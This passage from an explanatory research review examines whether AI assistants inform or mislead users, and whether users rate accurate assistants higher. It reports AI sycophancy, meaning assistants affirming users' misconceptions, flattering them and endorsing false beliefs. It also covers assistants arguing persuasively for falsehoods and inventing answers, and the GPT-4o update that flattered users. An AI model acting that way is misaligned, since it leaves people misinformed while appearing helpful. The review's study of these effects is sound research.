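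In the first four discussions, the assistant established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, while others received no feedback. The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

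| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: questions people were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: questions people were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: questions people were sure about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: questions people were sure about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. Even the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. People who had just received four wrong answers in a row were about as likely to accept the fifth answer as people who had received four right ones.

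The third experiment is the best measure of harm. In the first two, the assistant was right about the fifth question half the time regardless of its record, so people lost nothing on average by following it. In the third, participants already had the right answer and were 95% confident in it on average, but the assistant always argued for the wrong one. Without feedback, 48% of those whose assistant had always been wrong gave up their correct belief.

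Feedback also made people more willing to follow an assistant that had been right so far. After four correct answers, 67% of people with feedback accepted the wrong fifth answer, compared with 38% of those without it. Their trust was reasonable given the assistant's perfect record, but it made them more likely to accept its first mistake. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. That fits the high rates of agreement in people's first conversations, but the 29-point difference suggests that people can also gain trust, at least when they need a reason to go against something they feel sure of.

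People followed the assistant even when they noticed it was unreliable. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% adopted its answer to the fifth question. They also couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations about equally likely. A shopper who catches an assistant exaggerating a sponsored product's battery life might likewise assume it made an honest error.

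Buyers get more feedback on product claims they can easily check. If the results carry over to products, people will learn to discount an assistant that is wrong about a vacuum cleaner's weight but keep believing one that is wrong about how much dust escapes the filter. Researchers could test this by having participants ask an assistant about five invented machines and showing half of the participants the fact sheet after each conversation.

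Such a study should have the assistant give wrong answers only occasionally. Few people will use a shopping assistant that is wrong every time, and a 10% error rate would be much harder to notice than a 100% one. The participants in these experiments also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and had all five conversations in one sitting. Someone about to spend $220 may be more careful, but may also consult the assistant only once before buying.

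### When the truth is more persuasive

Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that false advice is less convincing than true advice, a difference that would reduce the damage false advice does. They pooled the conversations in which the truth of the assistant's answer didn't depend on its record. The assistant persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

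The gap depended on how confident people were to begin with. The truth had an estimated advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their answer, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with the right answer, the AI persuaded about 60% of those who were 90% confident to change it, compared with 82% of those who were 50% confident. Confidence made much less difference among people who started with the wrong answer. The AI persuaded 77% of those who were 90% confident and 83% of those who were 50% confident.

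These estimates come from exploratory analyses, and part of the advantage may come from the AI abandoning its position. It did so in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended the truth. When the researchers excluded these conversations, the overall advantage was no longer quite statistically significant, though the link with confidence remained.

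The advantage also seems to require a conversation. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. On the first four questions, those without feedback accepted 25% of the true hints that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones. Discussion may expose the weak points of a false claim, but it also makes an adviser more persuasive. On the fifth question, where the assistant was always wrong, 42% of people accepted its answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint.

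If confidence based on knowledge is what helps people resist false claims, shoppers who know nothing about the Brindle should find "40 minutes on full power" about as convincing as "12 minutes on full power". Experiments with invented products may therefore overstate how often people accept false claims about things they know well, but these experiments should be a better guide to how first-time buyers respond.

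However, confidence does little to protect people who lack knowledge. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

### Correcting misconceptions or agreeing with them

An assistant can also leave people misinformed by failing to correct what they already believe. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wines. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. They worked on one program with a chatbot that tended to correct their misconceptions, and on the other with a sycophantic chatbot that the researchers had told to affirm their beliefs, even wrong ones.

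Before and after using each chatbot, the students rated 12 statements about the program on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the sign of the ratings for false statements, so a positive number always meant a correct belief, and averaged the results. A student who was certain and correct about every statement would score 100.

Students' scores improved significantly with the corrective chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. The improvement came from beliefs that were wrong at the start, since neither chatbot significantly changed beliefs that were already right. These results are better evidence that the sycophantic chatbot left misconceptions in place than that it strengthened them, although Bo and colleagues describe the finding as sycophancy reinforcing misconceptions.

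The chatbots differed in how firmly they left students holding their beliefs, but not significantly in how many beliefs ended up on the right side of zero, so a true/false quiz would have missed the effect. Based on the study's statistical model, sycophancy lowered the belief score by about 22 points for students who seldom used chatbots, but only about 4 for frequent users.

The students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. They spent 47% of their working time acting on wrong or irrelevant advice when using the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% when using the corrective one. Yet they rated the two similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When asked to compare the chatbots, 17 of the 24 students mentioned nothing related to sycophancy. Twelve of those 17 noticed no difference, and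 the other five noticed something else, such as the tone or formatting.

With so few students, the true share who would fail to notice the sycophancy could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. Each student used both chatbots, which makes the comparison more informative than one between two separate groups of 12, but the study could still have missed a modest difference in ratings. It therefore doesn't establish that people like the two chatbots equally. The students did rate the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and thought their program had improved more with it.

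The conditions probably made the effect larger than it would be in everyday use. The researchers gave both chatbots a list of each student's likely misconceptions, which made the better one unusually good at correcting them. They also encouraged students to start from their own theories about what was wrong. Shoppers give a sycophantic assistant an opinion to agree with if they ask "The Brindle should be fine for my flat, right?" but not if they ask "Which vacuum cleaner should I buy?" A product study could randomly assign people to start with one question or the other.

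### Searching for a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths used a model to show how agreeable evidence can make even an ideal reasoner overconfident, and they tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic psychology task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers had to be even. Most people think of a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two".

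In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and how likely they thought it was to be right. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them a new example. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose the examples.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
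| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When the researchers let the chatbot choose which examples to give, people did about as badly as when it was instructed to confirm their guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise them but not how to choose examples, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. Flattery alone therefore doesn't explain the poor results. The examples probably matter more, because "8, 10, 12" fits both the true rule and the mistaken one.

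The fall in confidence in the random group is an improvement for anyone who was wrong. Suppose someone is 70% sure of a false rule and never finds the right one. If their confidence rises by 5.4 points, their Brier penalty rises from 0.49 to 0.57. If it falls by 56.8 points, the penalty drops to 0.02, because they now realize they don't know the rule.

In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guess. Some may have left in frustration. Even if everyone who dropped out of the random group had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still be roughly 25%, about four times that of people with the ordinary chatbot.

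The equivalent for products is an assistant that quotes owners' reviews. A shopper who says "I've heard the Brindle is great on carpet" might see three real reviews that agree. To test whether this selection misleads people, a researcher could show a second group of shoppers three random reviews and ask both groups how likely the Brindle is to clean a carpeted flat on one charge. If the second group is more accurate, the assistant's selection is misleading, even though every quotation is genuine. The effect may be weaker than in the number game, because shoppers can look up the one-star reviews. Owners also disagree with one another, so three random reviews are less informative than three examples of a fixed rule.

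### Advice that improves beliefs

Neither of these experiments had a group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether people are worse off with a sycophantic assistant than with none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group. Its 1,500 participants made decisions in tasks such as forecasting stock prices, dividing money and revising probabilities. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI.

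The AI gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Even so, on tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were more accurate than those who didn't, by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The AI's advice was slanted but still contained useful facts. People may also have allowed for the slant, since the AI moved weekly users of such tools further from their initial leaning than it moved other people. Bo and colleagues' finding that sycophancy had a smaller effect on frequent users is consistent with this.

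Advice can also make people more accurate but less well calibrated. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked people yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning. On their own, participants were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time, a gap of about 4 points. When other participants could revise their answers after seeing a language model's answer, their accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more, so the gap grew by 4.2 points. It grew by 7.6 points when participants also saw how confident the model was.

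Shops should be cautious about adding a label such as "95% match" to a recommendation. The red marks in the delivery-car experiment helped people because they drew attention to doubtful numbers. Sun and colleagues' models were badly overconfident, so showing people the models' confidence made their judgment worse without significantly improving their answers. A product study that scored only accuracy would have found that the model's answer helped, but missed that people had become too sure of themselves.

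Some of the best evidence that an AI can correct false beliefs comes from work on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A language model condensed each description into one statement. Participants rated how likely their statement was to be true from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI that argued against it, and rated it again.

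The discussions substantially reduced belief in the theories. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when its replies were half as long, and when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation. The effect was greatly weakened only when the AI tried to persuade people without using facts or reasoned arguments.

Their second experiment also had a control group who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The researchers accepted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. Some of those people will have given an unusually high first rating and would have given a lower second one anyway. Product researchers would face the same problem if they recruited only shoppers who wrongly believed that a warranty covered the battery. Without a control group, they would credit the assistant with some improvement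 that would have happened without it.

This success depends on the AI being right. The researchers told it to argue against theories that the evidence usually contradicts, while a shop may tell its assistant to sell. Jones and colleagues' assistant also gave specific arguments, and it talked many people out of correct answers. People who change their minds in response to good evidence will also do so in response to false evidence that is convincing.

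Studies of political advice show why researchers need to test knowledge instead of asking people whether they have learned something. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Its users were highly satisfied and mostly agreed that they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape". Those who already liked AI reported learning more, but they may just have rated their learning more generously. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), which analyzes 397 political conversations with a chatbot, treats changes in knowledge and confidence as separate outcomes. A shopping study should do the same, since a shopper who feels well informed about warranties may still be wrong about the battery's coverage.

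### Lessons from patient decision aids

Medical researchers have the most experience with measuring beliefs and satisfaction separately. They test patient decision aids, which are booklets, videos and websites that explain the options when no single choice is right for everyone. *The Meaning of Screening* summarizes a 2024 review of 209 trials with more than 107,000 people by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. Decision aids raised patients' knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made them 1.94 times as likely to judge their risks accurately. If 30% of patients would judge their risks accurately without an aid, 58% would with one. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* pooled four studies and found that aids made older people 2.27 times as likely to judge their risks accurately, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.27 to 4.06.

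The methods of these studies are easier to apply to AI assistants than the results are. The results show that well-made advice can inform people, but not that AI assistants do. Experts can check every sentence of a decision aid before any patient sees it, whereas an assistant writes a new answer for each user.

Nobody can know in advance whether a particular woman will develop breast cancer, so *Why Breast Cancer Risk by the Numbers Is Not Enough* compared women's estimates of their own risk with the result of a standard risk calculator. A product researcher could use the same method for a battery, since nobody knows on the day of purchase whether it will fail within three years. Shoppers' estimates of the risk could be compared with the failure rate in the manufacturer's warranty records.

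That study had only 34 women, but it shows why researchers shouldn't rely on ratings. The share of women with an accurate view of their risk rose from 52% to 70% after they used the decision aid, an increase that could be due to chance. Although about three in ten still had the wrong idea of their risk, 29 of the 33 women who answered said they would recommend the aid to a friend.

Trials of decision aids also show that the choice of questions affects whether a test can detect improvement. In *The effect of a decision aid intervention on decision making*, 95% of patients knew that daily aspirin could reduce their risk after using an aid about heart disease, up from 68%. (Medical advice on aspirin may have changed since.) But everyone already knew that quitting smoking would help, and nearly everyone knew about diet and exercise, so those scores had little or no room to improve. If a product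 quiz is full of facts that shoppers already know or can easily guess, a good assistant will look useless. Testing the questions first on people who haven't used the assistant would show which ones to drop.

Researchers also benefit from knowing which participants have already decided. *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* reviews trials with women whose genes put them at high risk of cancer. In one trial, a decision aid made women who were undecided at the start feel less torn about their choice, but had no clear effect on the others. Shoppers who come to an assistant with a product already in mind may be just as hard to influence. If researchers don't ask about this beforehand, they could wrongly conclude that the assistant has no effect when the participants had already chosen.

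Some trials also check whether patients' decisions fit their stated values. *The Meaning of Screening* reports that patients were more likely to choose in line with their values when the aid included exercises for clarifying them. By combining this check with a knowledge test, researchers can judge choices that depend on taste. Suppose two shoppers both buy the Brindle instead of its rival, the Calder, which costs $40 more and runs for 30 minutes on full power. One knows the run times and would rather recharge halfway through cleaning than pay the extra $40. The other also wants to save money but would gladly pay $40 to avoid recharging, and mistakenly thinks the two machines run equally long. Only the first shopper has made an informed choice.

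## Whether users rate accurate assistants more highly

In the invented marketplace, the delivery-car experiment and the programming study, people rated a misleading assistant about as highly as a more accurate alternative, or higher. Other studies have found that people give an assistant lower ratings for errors they can see, but that its manner, and whether it gives an answer at all, can affect ratings more.

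### The most reliable assistant got the lowest ratings

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four personas from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. They told the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position respectfully unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told a mildly sycophantic persona to disagree only very gently, and a strongly sycophantic one to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default persona had no special instructions.

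The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. They asked neutral questions from a general knowledge test, then used different questions to see how the personas responded when a user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Next, 200 people each talked with one of the personas about three policy topics, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. Participants rated their persona on five-point scales.

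| Persona | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Respect, relative to objective | Satisfaction, relative to objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The four personas had about the same knowledge, but the objective one was far better at sticking to a correct answer. People still found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default.

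Accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% with the default persona to 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic one, but users' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. Still, a developer using these ratings would reject the most reliable persona and have little basis for choosing among the other three.

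The accuracy figures measure the model's answers, not participants' beliefs. They also come from factual questions, while the ratings come from conversations about policy, where participants could reasonably disagree. The experiment therefore can't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Short conversations may also involve much less pressure than the test did. When a user only asked "Are you sure?", the personas wrongly changed their answers in between 4.2% and 15.4% of cases.

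Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the objective persona did it, because their instructions affected both how often the persona contradicted people and how it phrased the contradiction. The difference matters to developers. Suppose a shopper says the Brindle will run for 40 minutes on carpet. An assistant could reply, "No, it lasts 12 minutes on full power," or, "That's the low-power figure, which is easy to mix up. On carpet you'd get 12 minutes." If people rate the second reply as highly as one that agrees with them, the developer can improve ratings without giving up accuracy.

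People's confidence also fell more often with the objective persona, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the default, although the overall difference among the personas fell just short of significance after a correction for multiple tests. On a factual question, lower confidence would be an improvement for anyone who was wrong, but these discussions were about policy opinions, so there is no way to check whether it was an improvement here.

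In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them using a persona's feedback. People with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those with the default, but the AI-graded quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. A more reliable assistant may therefore not help much with an easy task.

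### A wrong answer can beat no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared how people react when an assistant admits it doesn't know something and when it guesses. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, such as whether spicy food can cause ulcers. Each question came with a correct answer, an invented one or, in some groups, a refusal. Participants rated how satisfied they were with every response and how accurate every answer seemed.

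| Response | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Perceived accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 3.8 | about 3.9 |
| Invented answer | about 3.0 | about 3.1 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 in 18 responses | 1.9 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 in 18 responses | 1.4 | not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | not asked |

Participants were about 0.8 points more satisfied with a correct answer than with an invented one, but at least 1.1 points more satisfied with an invented answer than with a refusal. They were neutral on average when asked in general terms whether they would rather get some answer than none, but their ratings of individual responses showed a much stronger preference for getting an answer.

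These ratings give an assistant a strong incentive to guess. If a guess has probability q of being right, its expected satisfaction is:

3.8q + 3.0(1 − q) = 3.0 + 0.8q

This is at least 3.0, so guessing beats refusing even when the guess is certain to be wrong.

Scoring the assistant on the accuracy of users' beliefs would create a different incentive. Suppose a shopper is 50% sure that the Brindle's warranty covers the battery and will become 80% sure of whatever answer the assistant gives. If the assistant refuses to answer, the shopper's Brier penalty stays at 0.25. A right answer lowers it to 0.04, and a wrong one raises it to 0.64. If the assistant's guess has probability q of being right, the expected penalty is 0.64 − 0.6q, so guessing helps only if q is above 0.65.

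Nahar and colleagues conclude that people can be more satisfied with an answer they recognize as less accurate. This is true of the averages, but participants didn't necessarily know that the invented answers were false. On average, they rated the accuracy of those answers slightly above the middle of the scale. Many may have found the answers plausible, which is a good reason to prefer them to nothing. The researchers measured how accurate an answer seemed, but to find out what people believed afterwards, they would have needed to ask a further question, such as "Can spicy food cause ulcers?"

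The refusals were also unusually unhelpful. When the assistant gave a reason at all, it said only that it couldn't find enough information or had found conflicting information. A shopping assistant could say that it can't find the battery terms, then link to the warranty. People might rate that more highly, and it would help them find the right answer.

Participants did not rate an assistant's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused to answer. Nahar and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't automatically see caution as good judgment. But participants would have been wrong to rate those answers higher in this experiment, because the researchers replaced equal numbers of correct and invented answers with refusals, so half of the remaining answers were wrong in every group. A fairer test would have the assistant refuse mostly when it would otherwise have been wrong.

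The result also depends on when people give the rating. Although people disliked individual refusals, their overall ratings of the assistant at the end did not differ significantly between groups. A developer who collects a rating after every answer would therefore see a large penalty for refusing that might not appear in a survey at the end. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the others. They were also worse than other participants at telling correct answers from invented ones.

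### Better ratings with no clear change in decisions

A large difference in ratings doesn't necessarily mean that people act on the advice differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The researchers would carry out the decision of anyone who won. Participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice.

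People rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations above the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness and quality of advice, which puts a typical AI conversation above roughly 80% of the human ones. But average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and these differences were not statistically significant. Compared with no advice, AI advice could plausibly have reduced donations by up to £10 or raised them by up to £1.

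Donations were similar partly because the AI and human advisers suggested similar amounts, averaging £36.70 and £35.90 respectively when they named a figure. The conversations differed much more in style. The AI wrote an average of 525 words, compared with 65 for a human adviser, and more often shared facts and explained its recommendation. It also affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. People who saw their adviser as more agreeable, whether human or AI, also tended to see it as less manipulative.

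There is no correct donation, so this experiment can't show whether people rated the more accurate adviser higher. Some of the AI's lead may have come from informing people better. Maier, Wong and colleagues could have tested this by asking participants what the charity does with a donation and scoring their answers against the charity's published accounts.

### Ratings fall when people see the mistake

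The best evidence that users rate accurate assistants more highly comes from experiments that make errors obvious. Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, showed 1,004 students in Spain screenshots of ChatGPT's advice for a three-day trip to Barcelona. About half also saw a note pointing out that a concert hall was not where the advice implied, a restaurant did not exist and a suggested route was a bad idea.

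The note lowered the advice's perceived accuracy from 4.53 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, a surprisingly small drop given that people had just read about three separate errors. In a second experiment with 241 students, the drop was larger, from 4.85 to 3.28.

Students in the second experiment also read a message about how the trip went for a friend who had followed the advice. Their willingness to follow the itinerary averaged 4.94 if the trip went well and 3.33 if it went badly. This supports asking for ratings after people see the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did with their hindsight ratings. But 47 students saw advice with errors and then read about a good outcome. A traveler who finds a pleasant café where the nonexistent restaurant should have been may forgive the error, so even a hindsight rating can be high because of luck.

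Rejón-Guardia and colleagues also report that errors did significantly more damage when a bad outcome made them obvious, but their test of that interaction gives a p-value of 0.183, which is not significant by the usual standard. The experiment supports the simpler conclusions that pointing out errors lowers perceived accuracy and that reading about a bad outcome lowers willingness to follow the advice.

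Shoppers react similarly. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an August 2026 journal article by Sayyed Khawar Abbas and colleagues, who had 590 consumers in 15 European countries read a scenario about a shopping assistant that gave either an accurate or an invented recommendation. On a measure of how far the assistant had fallen short of their expectations, people scored 4.48 if the recommendation was invented and 2.18 if it was accurate. People with higher scores tended to be more skeptical and have less trust, and those with less trust tended to have less intention to buy the product or keep using the assistant.

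Readers of these scenarios could evidently tell that something was wrong. The survey was also based on interviews with 25 people who had noticed an AI error while shopping. The results describe what happens after a shopper discovers a mistake and don't cover shoppers who never discover it, like those misled in the delivery-car experiment.

### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT and Claude

Developers of widely used assistants collect ratings on a much larger scale, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

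In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User ratings then failed to reveal the problem before the release. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, and the results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

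The episode is good evidence that a worse assistant can still receive favorable ratings. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the change, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not report what users believed, so the number of people the update misinformed is unknown. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognize the problem in the two days after the full release, which suggests that reading users' reports can reveal problems that average scores do not show.

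OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice users can judge later, but less with advice they can never fully judge.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of distorted beliefs in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They had a Claude model grade conversations for "reality distortion potential", the potential to give the user false beliefs. The potential counted as mild if the assistant let a small factual error pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information.

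Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The potential was severe in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, or about one in 1,300. The assistant distorted users' views more often by agreeing with what they already believed than by making things up.

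This is the closest that research on deployed assistants has come to comparing ratings with belief accuracy, but the grades describe the conversation, not what the user believed. Someone may enjoy hearing that their theory is brilliant without believing it. The model's grades were also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but it could still have confused mild cases with moderate ones. Subject matter could affect the comparison too, because the researchers found more potential for harm in conversations about relationships than in those about software, and people may give a thumbs-up more readily when they discuss their personal lives. Comparing conversations on the same subject would separate the effect of the subject from that of the distortion.

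In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some users, for example, had acted on a conspiracy theory the assistant had endorsed. The researchers consider this figure an underestimate, because people who later realize their mistake may never return to the conversation to mention it. Any thumbs-up these users gave at the time would remain in the developer's data.

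### When a rating is informative about accuracy

A rating can reflect an error only if the user notices it before rating. Suppose an assistant makes errors in a share e of its conversations, users notice a share v of those errors in time, and each noticed error costs D points. Then:

Average loss in rating = e × v × D

Suppose D, the drop in rating when a user notices an error, is 2 points. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time about things people can easily check, such as weight, might have half of its errors noticed and lose 0.10 points on average. Another assistant is wrong 20% of the time about how well batteries age, but users notice only a tenth of those errors. It loses 0.04 points on average, so it gets the better rating despite making errors twice as often.

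The assistants also have to be similar in other ways. The difference in this example is 0.06 points, while the objective persona scored 0.64 points below the default for satisfaction. A difference in tone, length or willingness to guess can easily outweigh a difference in accuracy. Ratings are more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant that differ only in their facts, such as one with last year's product catalog and one with this year's.

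Asking users about accuracy instead of satisfaction may not help much. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants rated correct answers about 0.8 points higher than invented ones on both questions. The user's knowledge matters more than the wording of the question. A first-time buyer of the Brindle can only judge whether an answer about its run time sounds right, while someone who already owns one can judge the answer itself.

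Low ratings are often more informative than high ones. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Suppose 10% of answers contain an error, and users give a thumbs-down to 30% of those answers and to 2% of the rest. An answer with a thumbs-down then has about a 63% chance of containing an error, while an answer without one still has about a 7% chance. A developer can therefore use complaints to find answers worth checking, but a lack of complaints is only weak evidence that users were well informed.
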